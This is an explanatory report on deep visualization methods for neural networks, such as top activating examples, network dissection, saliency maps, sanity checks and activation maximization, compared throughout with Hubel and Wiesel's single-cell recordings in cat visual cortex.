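# Deep visualization of neural networks and the comparison with biological neurons

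## Preferred stimuli in brains and in artificial networks

Deep visualization is a family of methods for showing, in pictures, what the parts of a deep neural network respond to. A deep neural network is a computer program made of many small calculating elements in successive layers. It learns its behaviour from examples, and this training produces a long list of numbers with no explanation of what they mean. Deep visualization tries to provide that explanation, mostly by looking for the images that make a chosen element respond most strongly. Neuroscientists have studied brain cells in this way since the 1950s, and *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the methods for artificial networks, starts from those older experiments. This report calls the artificial elements "units" and uses "neuron" and "cell", without an adjective,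 for the biological kind.

### Recording from one cell

To find out what a brain cell responds to, an experimenter can place a fine metal electrode beside it, show the animal one picture after another, and count the electrical impulses the cell fires. The picture that produces the highest firing rate is the cell's preferred stimulus.

The best-known experiments of this kind began in 1958, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel started recording from the primary visual cortex of anaesthetized cats, the region where signals from the eyes first reach the cerebral cortex. They worked in the laboratory of Stephen Kuffler, who had already found that cells in the retina respond well to small round spots, so they tried spots too. For about a month they had very little success. Hubel's Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* (1981), describes how they found a better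 stimulus by accident. They had spent three or four hours on one cell with almost no result when it began to fire rapidly as they pushed a glass slide with a black dot on it into the projecting instrument. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it fired only when that line lay within a narrow range of angles.

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, then mapped such cells systematically. They recorded from several hundred and studied 45 closely, for two to nine hours each. They shone a small spot of light at one point after another and noted whether the firing rose or fell. A cell's receptive field is the area where light changes its firing. In the cortex, these fields often had a long, narrow excitatory or inhibitory strip with areas of the opposite kind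 on either side.

This layout explains the preferred stimulus. One cell had a vertical excitatory strip in the middle of its field. A vertical slit of light covered the strip and left the inhibitory flanks dark, so the cell fired strongly. A horizontal slit covered a small part of the strip and a larger area of the flanks, and the cell did not respond. A large spot over the whole field had no effect either, because excitation and inhibition cancelled out.

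Three years later Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, sorted 303 cortical cells into 233 simple and 70 complex ones. A map of a simple cell's responses to small spots roughly predicted its responses to other shapes. A line had to lie in the right place and at the right angle, and turning it by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually cut the response sharply or abolished it. Maps made with spots did not predict the responses of complex cells. One complex cell fired for a black horizontal bar anywhere in a field about five degrees wide (ten times the width of the full moon), but not for a bar tipped by more than 10 degrees. Another responded to a vertical edge anywhere along a stretch of about 16 degrees.

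Neuroscientists describe this contrast in terms of selectivity, which is how much more strongly a cell responds to some inputs than to others, and invariance, which is a response that stays high while the input changes in some respect. Simple and complex cells are both selective for the angle of a line, but a simple cell is also selective for its position, while a complex cell is largely invariant to position inside its receptive field. Hubel proposed that a complex cell receives signals from many simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different positions, so that a line in any of those positions excites it. He inferred this wiring from the responses and had not observed it. The two groups may also not be sharply separated. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, scored 10,228 mouse cells by how much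 the images that excite each one can differ, and found a continuous spread, with simulated simple and complex cells at the two ends.

When a stimulus varies along one scale, such as the angle of a line, an experimenter can plot the cell's average firing rate against it. This plot is called a tuning curve, and its peak marks the cell's preferred stimulus on that scale. Experimenters use an average because the cell's response varies between presentations of the same stimulus.

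This search takes time, and the experimenter can only find the best stimulus among those tried. Hubel and Wiesel sometimes needed several hours to locate a cell's receptive field and work out what excited the cell. In the 1959 paper, they warned that 45 cells were a small sample and that their electrodes might have missed smaller cells and cells that rarely fire unprompted.

### Units, layers and gradients

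A unit performs a short calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed number called a weight, adds up the products and subtracts a threshold. If the result is positive, that is the unit's output; if not, the output is zero. The output is the unit's activation, the counterpart of a firing rate. With inputs x, weights w and threshold t, a common form of the activation is

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ − t)

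Take a unit whose inputs are nine pixels, in three rows of three, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Let the weights in every row be −1, 2, −1, and let the threshold be 1. The middle column now works as an excitatory strip and the outer columns as inhibitory flanks. The weights are invented for the example, and with them the unit behaves much like the cat cell with the upright strip:

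| Stimulus | Weighted sum | Activation of the unit | Cat cell recorded by Hubel and Wiesel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small spot in the centre | 2 | 1 | weak response |
| Vertical line through the centre | 6 | 5 | strong response |
| Horizontal line through the centre | 0 | 0 | no response |
| Light over the whole field | 0 | 0 | no response |

A layer is a set of units at the same stage of the calculation. The first layer takes its inputs from the pixels, and each later layer takes its inputs from the activations of the previous layer. A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies copies of the same detector, all with the same small set of weights, at every position in the picture. These copies form a channel, which researchers usually count as one unit because the copies all detect the same pattern.

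Many such networks also contain pooling steps, which keep only the largest activation (or the average) of a channel over neighbouring positions. If a pooling step follows the line detector above, its output is high for a vertical line anywhere in the neighbourhood. Complex cells have the same invariance, and Hubel proposed that it arises in much the same way. The similarity has a historical cause. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) traces the design of convolutional networks back to neuroscientists' account of vision as a series of stages that extract simple features and pool them. A trained network may still end up with different detectors from a brain's, because training, rather than the designer, sets its weights.

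An image classifier is a network that has one unit in its last layer for each category, such as "bell pepper" or "volcano", and converts the activations of those units into probabilities. For most of their examples, Nguyen and colleagues use a classifier that distinguishes 1,000 categories.

Training depends on gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers that gives, for each adjustable quantity, how fast a result would rise or fall if that quantity changed slightly. During training, the adjustable quantities are the weights and the result is the network's error. Deep visualization often keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of one unit's activation with respect to the pixels.

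The calculation is simple for the line detector because, as long as the unit is active, the gradient for each pixel is that pixel's weight. A hazy vertical line, with brightness 0.6 in the middle column and 0.2 on either side, gives an activation of 1.4. Changing every pixel by 0.1 times its gradient raises the middle column to 0.8, lowers the sides to 0.1 and increases the activation to 3.2. A second step of the same size gives a clean white line on black and an activation of 5, the highest this unit can reach with brightnesses between 0 and 1. The calculation reveals that the unit detects vertical lines, without guesswork or an accident like the one with the edge of a glass slide. The search is harder for units in deeper layers, where the gradient changes as the picture changes. It takes many small steps and can stop at an image that gives a higher activation than similar images but not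 the highest possible.

### How much an experimenter can observe

Both fields measure responses to a set of stimuli, but researchers can collect much more of this data from artificial networks. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher on artificial networks, explains why these networks are easier to study. A researcher can record every unit's response to millions of images without recording noise, return to exactly the same units later, read every weight, and easily switch units off. A neuroscientist soon loses access to any given cell, since electrodes cannot stay in forever and animals die, and no other animal has that same cell. Artificial networks also reuse weights, which leaves fewer distinct units to study. The essay compares about 150 million neurons in human primary visual cortex with roughly 1,000 distinct units in the early layers of InceptionV1, a much-studied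 image classifier. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) similarly states that neuroscientists put considerable effort into working with few, noisy measurements, a problem that researchers on artificial networks do not have.

Researchers can now record from far more neurons than they could with a single electrode. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* presents activity from around 75,000 neurons in one mouse, together with an electron-microscope reconstruction of more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, the junctions between neurons. However, a map of synapses doesn't give their weights, and recording time with a living animal is still short. Ding and colleagues showed their mice 5,100 different photographs for half a second each, repeating 100 of them ten times to check how reliably the cells responded.

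A set of 5,100 photographs is small for a search. The same team ran more than 41 million pieces of natural images through a computer model fitted to the cells, and only 0.006 percent reached 85 percent of the response the model predicted for a cell's best synthetic image. At that rate, 5,100 photographs would contain less than one such image on average.

### From a picture to an explanation

Deep visualization uses the easy access to networks in several ways. Researchers can run many real images through a network and keep those that activate a unit most, called its top dataset examples. They can mark the parts of a single image that contributed to a response, producing a heatmap called an attribution map or saliency map. They can also use gradient steps like those above to build a new image that makes the unit respond as strongly as possible. This is called activation maximization or feature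 visualization, and Klindt and colleagues liken it to recording from single cells with an electrode.

None of these pictures is an explanation yet. To get from "this image excites the unit most" to "the network uses this unit to detect such things", one has to accept three claims:

1. The search has found the preferred stimulus, and no very different input excites the unit more.
2. The preferred stimulus describes the unit's whole response, including its weak and middling activations.
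3. The unit matters to what the network does.

Work on brains gives reasons for caution about any search for a neuron's preferred stimulus. Hubel and Wiesel spent their first month showing cortical cells the wrong kind of stimulus, until a cell responded to the shadow cast by the edge of a glass slide. If that edge had been softer, they might have gone on for longer believing that these cells barely respond to anything.

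Even a correct preferred stimulus can mislead. A picture of one line in one place excites a complex cell as strongly as any other, but it doesn't show that the cell would respond equally well to the line somewhere else. The strongest response is also not always the most informative. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, took a model cell with a bell-shaped tuning curve and calculated how much its firing reduces an observer's uncertainty about the stimulus. When the firing varied little between repeats, the cell was most informative about stimuli 37 degrees to either side of the peak, on the slopes of the curve, where a small change in the stimulus changes the firing much more than it does at the peak. With four times as much noise, the cell was most informative about stimuli at the peak. In one set of recordings from visual cortex, cells with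 the average firing rate belonged to the noisy case, which gives some support to labeling a cell by its peak. An artificial unit has no random noise, so its slopes may deserve more attention. However, Butts and Goldman also count as noise any change in the stimulus that the chosen scale leaves out, and photographs vary in many ways at once, so an artificial unit's responses to them may still be noisy in this sense.

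Recording alone cannot show whether a response matters. Physiologists have long tested this by removing tissue and watching the animal's behaviour. Hubel and Wiesel cited a 1937 study in which cats kept some ability to tell brightnesses apart after losing the primary visual cortex on both sides. This fitted Hubel and Wiesel's own observation that cells there respond poorly to diffuse light. The counterpart in a network is ablation, which means switching a unit off to see what changes.

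All three claims also assume that the single cell or unit is the right thing to study. Klindt and colleagues link this assumption to the "single neuron doctrine", the hypothesis that individual sensory neurons encode individually meaningful features. They point out that many neurons and units respond to several unrelated things, and that in these cases a combination of units may encode the meaningful feature.

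Moving between brains and networks also requires assuming that findings about one carry over to the other, and the evidence for this is divided. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* cites work suggesting that artificial networks store information in a more tangled form than brains do. But Klindt and colleagues applied one method of analysis to an image network and to three sets of recordings from visual areas of the brain, and found that their conclusions largely held for both. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* raises a more practical doubt about the preferred images that neuroscientists compute from a network fitted to a brain cell. Parts of such an image may excite the fitted network without being necessary to excite the cell. If the cell responds strongly when the animal is shown the image, this confirms that the image as a whole works, but not which parts are necessary.

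## Using real images: strongest examples, labels and heatmaps

The most direct way to learn what a unit detects is to present many stimuli and note which ones produce a strong response, as Hubel and Wiesel did with cats. For an artificial network, the stimuli can be a million existing photographs.

### The photographs that activate a unit most

*A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (Shahroudnejad, 2021) describes the usual procedure. The researcher runs many images through the trained network, records one unit's activation for each image, and displays the parts of the images that produced the highest values. A channel has a separate activation at every position, so the researcher finds the position of the highest one and crops the photograph to the receptive field there, which is the only part of the image that could have influenced that activation.

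Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, studied an eight-layer classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They randomly sampled channels and displayed the nine strongest examples for each. In the second layer, the examples shared corners and edges between colours. In the third, they shared textures such as mesh, or contained printed text. Some fourth-layer channels responded to dogs' faces or birds' legs. Some fifth-layer channels responded to whole objects, such as keyboards, or to dogs in many poses.

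Different features often appear together in photographs, so a unit's strongest examples may not show which one it responds to. If all nine show a dog on a lawn, the unit may respond to the dog's face, to fur or to grass. Zeiler and Fergus found a channel in the fifth layer whose nine patches seemed to have little in common. Another method, explained below, showed that the channel was responding to the grass in the background, so a label based on the foreground objects would have been wrong.

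A larger collection doesn't solve this problem if nearly all its dogs stand on grass. The researcher needs photographs that show one candidate feature without the other, such as a dog on a sofa or an empty lawn, and these often rank lower. A unit that detects fur will probably respond somewhat to bears and rugs, while a grass unit will respond to golf courses. It therefore helps to sample a few examples from every level of activation, as well as the strongest ones.

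Weaker examples can also reveal something that the strongest ones miss. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) describe a channel whose nine strongest examples were all dog faces. When they pointed a camera at a cat lying on a flowered blanket, the channel also responded to the flowers. Nine images are less than a thousandth of one percent of ImageNet, so they can leave out part of what a unit responds to. This one channel doesn't show how often the strongest examples mislead, but experiments with human participants, described later, address that question.

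### Watching units respond to a webcam

Yosinski and colleagues noticed the flowers with a tool they had built to display a network's activations while a camera is running. The fifth convolutional layer of their network has 256 channels, and each appears on the screen as a small grey picture of 13 by 13 points, arranged like the scene in front of the camera. A bright point in the upper left means that the channel is strongly active in that part of the scene. The user can select a channel to see the nine training photographs that activate it most strongly, along with synthetic images that excite it, made with several penalties to keep them recognizable.

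The user can change one thing at a time, which a fixed collection of images doesn't allow. Someone who suspects that a channel responds to faces can move closer, turn sideways, cover half their face or dim the lights. In this kind of test, channel 151 of the fifth layer responded to human faces, a cat's face and the faces of lions in a photograph, and it stayed active as size, pose and lighting changed. Its nine strongest training examples all showed humans, so a description based on them alone would have been too narrow.

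The network was not trained to label faces, since none of ImageNet's 1,000 categories is "face". Yosinski and colleagues explain that many of the photographs contain faces, and that detecting them helps the network choose the category later. They found similar channels for text, flowers, fruit and shoulders. They had not expected so many recognizable things to have their own channels, although they add that other channels didn't correspond to any natural part.

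The camera also showed that the network's probabilities were unstable when none of the 1,000 categories was in view, as in most household scenes. They jumped in response to tiny changes, often just webcam noise, rather than staying low and steady for every category, as one might expect. This instability was in the last three layers, while much of the calculation in the earlier layers was steadier.

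With live viewing, as in Hubel and Wiesel's early experiments, people find only what they think of trying or come across by luck. The response to the flowers on the blanket was a lucky find, like the response to the edge of the glass slide. People also can't hold objects in front of a camera for every unit in a large network, so researchers have looked for ways to label units automatically.

### Automatic labels

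Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compare the places where a unit is active with the places where people have marked a concept. They assembled a collection of images with labels for more than a thousand concepts: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For most of these the labels mark the exact pixels, so that a photograph of a street might have separate outlines for the car, its wheel and the road. The method then works as follows:

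1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only the highest 0.5 percent of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge the unit's map of activations to the size of the image, and mark every pixel above the threshold. This is the unit's region.
4. Compare the unit's region with the region of each concept, and give the unit the label of the concept that matches best.

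The measure of the match is the overlap score, also called intersection over union:

overlap score = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in at least one of them

Suppose the unit's region covers 400 pixels, the region marked "dog" covers 600, and 200 pixels belong to both. Then 400 + 600 − 200 = 800 pixels belong to at least one region, and the score is 200/800 = 0.25. A perfect match would score 1. In practice, the method sums the numerator and denominator separately over the whole collection before dividing, so that a chance match in one photograph doesn't determine the label.

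Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for its best concept if the score was above 0.04. This is a low bar, since an overlap of 39 pixels between the same two regions would be enough. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the method for this, and adds that only a small fraction of units passed even in the network that Bau and colleagues rated most interpretable. However, the scores are low partly because of how they are calculated. A region that covers 0.5 percent of the pixels can score at most 0.1 against a concept that covers 5 percent of them, even if the whole region lies inside the concept. A low score may therefore mean that the unit marks only part of a large thing, such as the horizon in a picture of the sky.

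The better check is to ask people whether the labels fit. Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images for each unit, with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They included only units for which raters had already agreed with a human-written label. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of the human ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent, which Bau and colleagues attribute to the image collection having too few simple colours and textures to describe such units. A unit that detects something the collection doesn't label gets a poor label or none.

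They also used the score to test whether single units are special. They randomly mixed the 256 units of one layer, so that each new unit was a weighted combination of all the old ones. This loses no information, because undoing the mixing restores the network's exact answers. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a matching detector fell by 80 percent. This supports studying single units over random combinations of them, but leaves open whether some carefully chosen combinations would match human concepts even better.

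Later methods are less restricted to a fixed list of labels. One approach searches for logical combinations of concepts, such as "bed or sofa". It starts with the best single concepts, combines each with every other concept, keeps the combinations with the highest overlap and repeats. Because the search can keep adding concepts to raise the overlap, it tends to find high values, so the overlap is no longer an independent check on the label. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) proposes a separate measure for judging the results.

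Vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together, remove the need for the list. Given a unit's strongest examples, such a model can describe in ordinary words what they share. But the examples limit how accurate the description can be. A model that is given nine images of dogs on grass can't tell any better than a person whether the dogs or the grass activated the unit. One can test a description by collecting new images that fit it and others that don't, including grass without dogs, and checking whether the unit's activations differ as the description predicts.

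Any of these labels can be accurate without explaining what the unit does in the network. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* points out that a unit's match with "dog" does not show that removing the unit would harm the network's ability to recognize dogs.

### Heatmaps over a single image

A label summarizes a unit's behaviour over thousands of images, whereas an attribution map explains one response to one image. The response is often an output unit's score, such as the score for "dog".

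The simplest way to make a heatmap is to cover parts of the image. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. With a picture of a Pomeranian, the probability of the right answer dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and if a ball in the picture remained visible, the network's answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active channel in the fifth layer responded to the lettering, but the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel. The map is easy to interpret because it shows how much the score falls when each region is covered, but each position of the square requires a new run of the network.

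**The input gradient** requires a single pass backwards through the network. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compute the gradient of one category's score with respect to every pixel. Each pixel has three colour values and so three gradients, of which they keep the largest, ignoring sign. The resulting map shows which pixels would change the score most if they changed very slightly, so it can differ from the grey square's result. For the line detector in the previous section, the gradient is the same for a clean line as for a hazy one, so the map shows the detector and hardly anything about the picture. In a deep network the gradient does depend on the image, but it still describes only tiny changes.

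**Deconvolution**, the method that revealed the grass, shows which pattern in an image produced a particular activation. Zeiler and Fergus first run the image through the network and record which position supplied the maximum at each pooling step. They keep the activation being explained and set all others in its layer to zero. Then they work back to the pixels one layer at a time, returning each value to the position that supplied the maximum, setting negative values to zero, and applying the layer's weights in reverse. The result resembles a faint piece of the original photograph containing only the structures that contributed to the activation. These pictures also revealed faults in the first two layers of an earlier, prize-winning network, and Zeiler and Fergus improved its accuracy by giving it smaller detectors placed closer together.

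Simonyan and colleagues proved that deconvolution is almost the same calculation as the gradient. The two differ only at the step where a unit turns negative values into zero. The gradient blocks the backward signal wherever the unit was inactive on the way forward. Deconvolution blocks the backward signal wherever that signal is negative, whether or not the unit was active.

**Guided backpropagation** applies both rules. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced it because deconvolution gave no recognizable structure for the higher layers of their network, which had no pooling steps. A signal survives only if the unit was active and the signal is positive, so the map traces the parts of the image that raised the response through an unbroken chain of active units. Invented numbers make the difference between the three rules clear:

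| Input to the unit, going forward | Signal arriving from above, going back | Passed on by the gradient | Passed on by deconvolution | Passed on by guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation produces by far the sharpest pictures of the three, with clean outlines of eyes and fur. But discarding every negative signal makes the pictures less specific to a category. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) applied the method to a photograph of a cat and a dog, once for the category "tiger cat" and once for "boxer". The two maps were nearly identical, and each showed both animals.

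**Grad-CAM**, their own method, asks which regions count in favour of one category. It stops at the last convolutional layer, where channels respond to fairly complex things but still have positions. For each channel k, with activations A_k, it averages the gradient of the category's score S over all positions. This gives the channel's importance for the category:

α_k = average over positions of ∂S/∂A_k

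It then adds up the channels' maps, each multiplied by its importance, and sets negative results to zero:

map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

For the category "tiger cat", for example, a channel for striped fur might have an importance of 0.5 and a channel for dogs' noses −0.3. Where their activations are 4 and 1, the map's value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. Where they are 0 and 5, the sum is −1.5, which is negative, so the map is blank there. In the photograph of the cat and the dog, the map for each category covered only that animal.

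The map has only 14 by 14 values in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used, which is too coarse to show whether the stripes or the ears determined the output. To add fine detail, they multiplied it by the guided backpropagation map and called the product Guided Grad-CAM.

### Scrambling the weights

An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of the answer "bird" even if the network did not use it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) illustrate this with an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without a trained network. Its pictures look strikingly like some attribution maps.

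Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for heatmaps. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map after each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same picture no matter how many layers were randomized. In the second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had classified it correctly.

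Two other methods fell in between. Both multiply a gradient by the image itself, and one of them, integrated gradients, first averages the gradient over a series of images running from a blank one to the photograph. After the scrambling, the bird was still visible in their maps. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the category, no longer had any relation to the original ones, so the maps did not match the originals on a measure that includes signs.

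*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) argues that guided backpropagation fails because it, like deconvolution, partly reconstructs the input image, a process unrelated to the network's decision. The results of a follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), fit this account, since every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to the scrambling.

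Two replies dispute how much the tests prove. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the problem lies in the test images. A photograph of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both give a map of the digit, and this agreement is not evidence for or against the method. They made images that contained a digit and often a rectangle or a circle, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and its maps for a random network looked different from both. It also passed the test on pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only one of the two determined the right answer.

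This result is consistent with the nearly identical maps of the cat and the dog. Those maps were for two categories in the same network, whereas Yona and Greenfeld compared networks with different training. Guided backpropagation may well reflect what a network has learned to respond to but be useless for explaining why it chose one category over another.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scoring. The test gives higher scores to maps that change more, so random noise scores very well despite containing no information. They also explain why a good map might stay partly the same. Scrambling the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and if no unit in the lower layers responds to the smooth surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output, whatever the weights above them are. When they instead replaced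 parts of the image with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation predicted the effect substantially better than the plain gradient did.

The replies weaken the case for discarding a method because it failed the test on ordinary photographs. They also make passing the test weaker evidence for a method, which matters more today because researchers still use the test to support new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a low correlation between its maps before and after scrambling, and interprets this as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. Binder and colleagues' argument implies that maps of pure noise would also have a low correlation. Covering the highlighted regions and measuring the drop in the score tests the claim more directly, although photographs with covered regions are also unlike the images used to train the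 network.

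## Building an image that excites an artificial neuron

Activation maximization builds a new image to excite a unit, so it doesn't depend on finding photographs that show one feature without another. For a unit that detects dogs' faces, the image should show a face without a lawn, because grass would not increase the activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argue that the method's strength is that it separates what causes a response from what merely tends to appear with the cause.

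An unexpected object in an image built this way suggests that the network responds to that object. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) describes images built for a classifier's "dumbbell" category, in which every dumbbell came with a muscular arm. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The photographs that most excited the dumbbell neuron would have shown arms too, but they would not have shown whether the network used them.

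### Following the gradient

The procedure repeats the kind of gradient step described earlier for the line detector:

1. Freeze the network's weights.
2. Start with an image of random noise, or a blank one.
3. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to every pixel.
4. Change each pixel by a small amount in proportion to its gradient.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the activation stops rising, or for a set number of steps.

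Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method and named it. With x for the image, a(x) for the unit's activation and ε for the step size, each step is

x ← x + ε · ∂a/∂x

Suppose a unit has two inputs, with weights 3 and 4, and a threshold of zero. For the input (1, 0), its activation is 3. The gradient is (3, 4), so a step of size 0.1 adds (0.3, 0.4) and gives the input (1.3, 0.4), with an activation of 5.5. Each further step adds another 2.5, so the activation grows without limit. Most of this growth comes from making the input larger, which reveals nothing about what the unit detects.

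Erhan and colleagues therefore fixed the input's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. After each step they rescaled the image to the average length of the training examples. If the length in the two-input example is fixed at 1, the search settles down:

| Steps taken | Input, no limit | Activation | Input, length fixed at 1 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 3 | (1, 0) | 3 |
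| 1 | (1.3, 0.4) | 5.5 | (0.96, 0.29) | 4.0 |
| 2 | (1.6, 0.8) | 8 | (0.88, 0.48) | 4.6 |
| 3 | (1.9, 1.2) | 10.5 | (0.80, 0.60) | 4.8 |

The best input of length 1 is (0.6, 0.8), which gives an activation of 5. Its two values are in the same proportion as the weights. This holds for any unit in the first layer, so a researcher can display a unit's weights to see its best input, but this shortcut doesn't work for deeper layers.

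Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to an ImageNet classifier and replaced the fixed length with a penalty, which makes the goal

x* = argmax over x of [a(x) − R(x)]

Here x* is the image with the highest value of activation minus penalty, and R(x) is larger for images that the researcher considers implausible. Simonyan and colleagues used R(x) = λ‖x‖², the squared length times a chosen constant λ. Each step now follows two gradients, with a separate step size for each:

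x ← x + ε₁ · ∂a/∂x − ε₂ · ∂R/∂x

In the two-input example, λ = 2.5 gives (0.6, 0.8) again, and a weaker penalty of λ = 0.5 gives (3, 4). For a single unit this simple, the penalty changes the size of the best input but not its pattern. In a deep network, it can change both.

To test whether the search reaches different peaks from different starting points, Erhan and colleagues started from nine random images for each unit. Their networks were small by later standards, with three layers of units trained on handwritten digits or on patches of photographs 12 pixels wide. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations, which surprised them because a third-layer unit could easily have had many peaks. They also fed each pattern to the other units and found that it mostly excited the unit they had built it for. Nguyen and colleagues report in a later survey that searches in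 larger classifiers often converge on similar images too. This agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, since all the starts were the same kind of noise, and a unit may have other preferred images that such starts rarely reach.

### Why the raw result looks like noise

In a large image classifier, the basic procedure easily raises the activation but usually produces an image that looks like coloured static. In one example from the survey, a well-known classifier labels an image built for its "bell pepper" unit as a bell pepper, though no person would.

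Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offer an explanation based on simple addition. Suppose a unit has n inputs whose weights have an average size of m, ignoring sign. If every input shifts by a small amount ε in the direction that its weight favours, the activation rises by

increase = ε × m × n

A colour image 224 pixels high and wide contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, shifting each value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation adds about 15 to it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each shift is only two or three times the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can store. Shifts of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel, typically changing the activation by only about 0.04 if all the weights are equally large. Gradient ascent finds the directions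 in which nearly all the shifts add up.

Goodfellow and colleagues set out to explain adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them. They showed that even a classifier without intermediate layers is vulnerable. The error rate of one that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 to 99 percent when the researchers shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range.

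Deep networks do not add up their inputs so simply, and later work has disputed this part of the argument. A network whose units output either zero or a weighted sum behaves like a patchwork of linear functions. Goodfellow and colleagues' account requires an image and its altered copy to lie on the same patch. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they usually don't, and that the path between them crosses more patches than a path in a random direction. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reviews several rival accounts. According to one, the changes contain patterns that people overlook but that help to tell categories apart. Researchers have trained working classifiers on adversarial examples alone, which supports this account. If it is right, some of the static shows what the network detects, even though people can't read it.

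Addition explains why small changes are enough, but not why they form such fine-grained patterns. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest that the cause lies in the first layer. They found that detectors for broad edges had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for detectors of the finest edges, probably because photographs contain less fine detail. A later unit that uses both kinds may need larger weights for the fine ones. Backpropagation would then multiply the gradient by those larger weights, so fine detail would grow fastest. Olah and colleagues point to pooling and to convolutions that skip positions, which both pass the gradient back unevenly to neighbouring pixels and leave a checkerboard pattern in it.

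### Images that fool a classifier

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, showed that a network can classify a meaningless picture with high confidence. They mostly used an evolutionary search, which needs no gradient. It changes an image at random and keeps the result if the network gives it a higher probability for some category than it gave any earlier image. With a network for handwritten digits, every run took fewer than 50 rounds to produce unrecognizable images for all ten digits, each classified with at least 99.99 percent confidence.

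The ImageNet classifier was harder to fool when the search changed pixels independently. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across the 1,000 categories was 21.6 percent, although images for 45 categories reached 99 percent. The search did much better when it evolved formulas that calculate each pixel's colour from its position, which tend to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns. The median reached 88 percent after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for photographs. Gradient ascent also produced mostly unrecognizable images with 99.99 percent confidence, so the problem is not specific to one kind of search.

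The patterned images shared some features with the objects they were classified as. The one for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues argue that such features are enough because a classifier only has to tell its categories apart. It divides all possible images among them, including the vast majority that look nothing like photographs, so an image can fall well within the starfish category without resembling a starfish as a whole. Many of the images also repeated a single element, and removing some of the copies lowered the network's confidence slightly. This suggests that the network responded more to the parts than to their arrangement.

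Some of the features the search exploited were specific to one network. When two ImageNet networks differed only in their random starting weights, they gave the same top label to about 64 percent of the images evolved for one of them. For two networks with different designs, the figure was about 20 percent.

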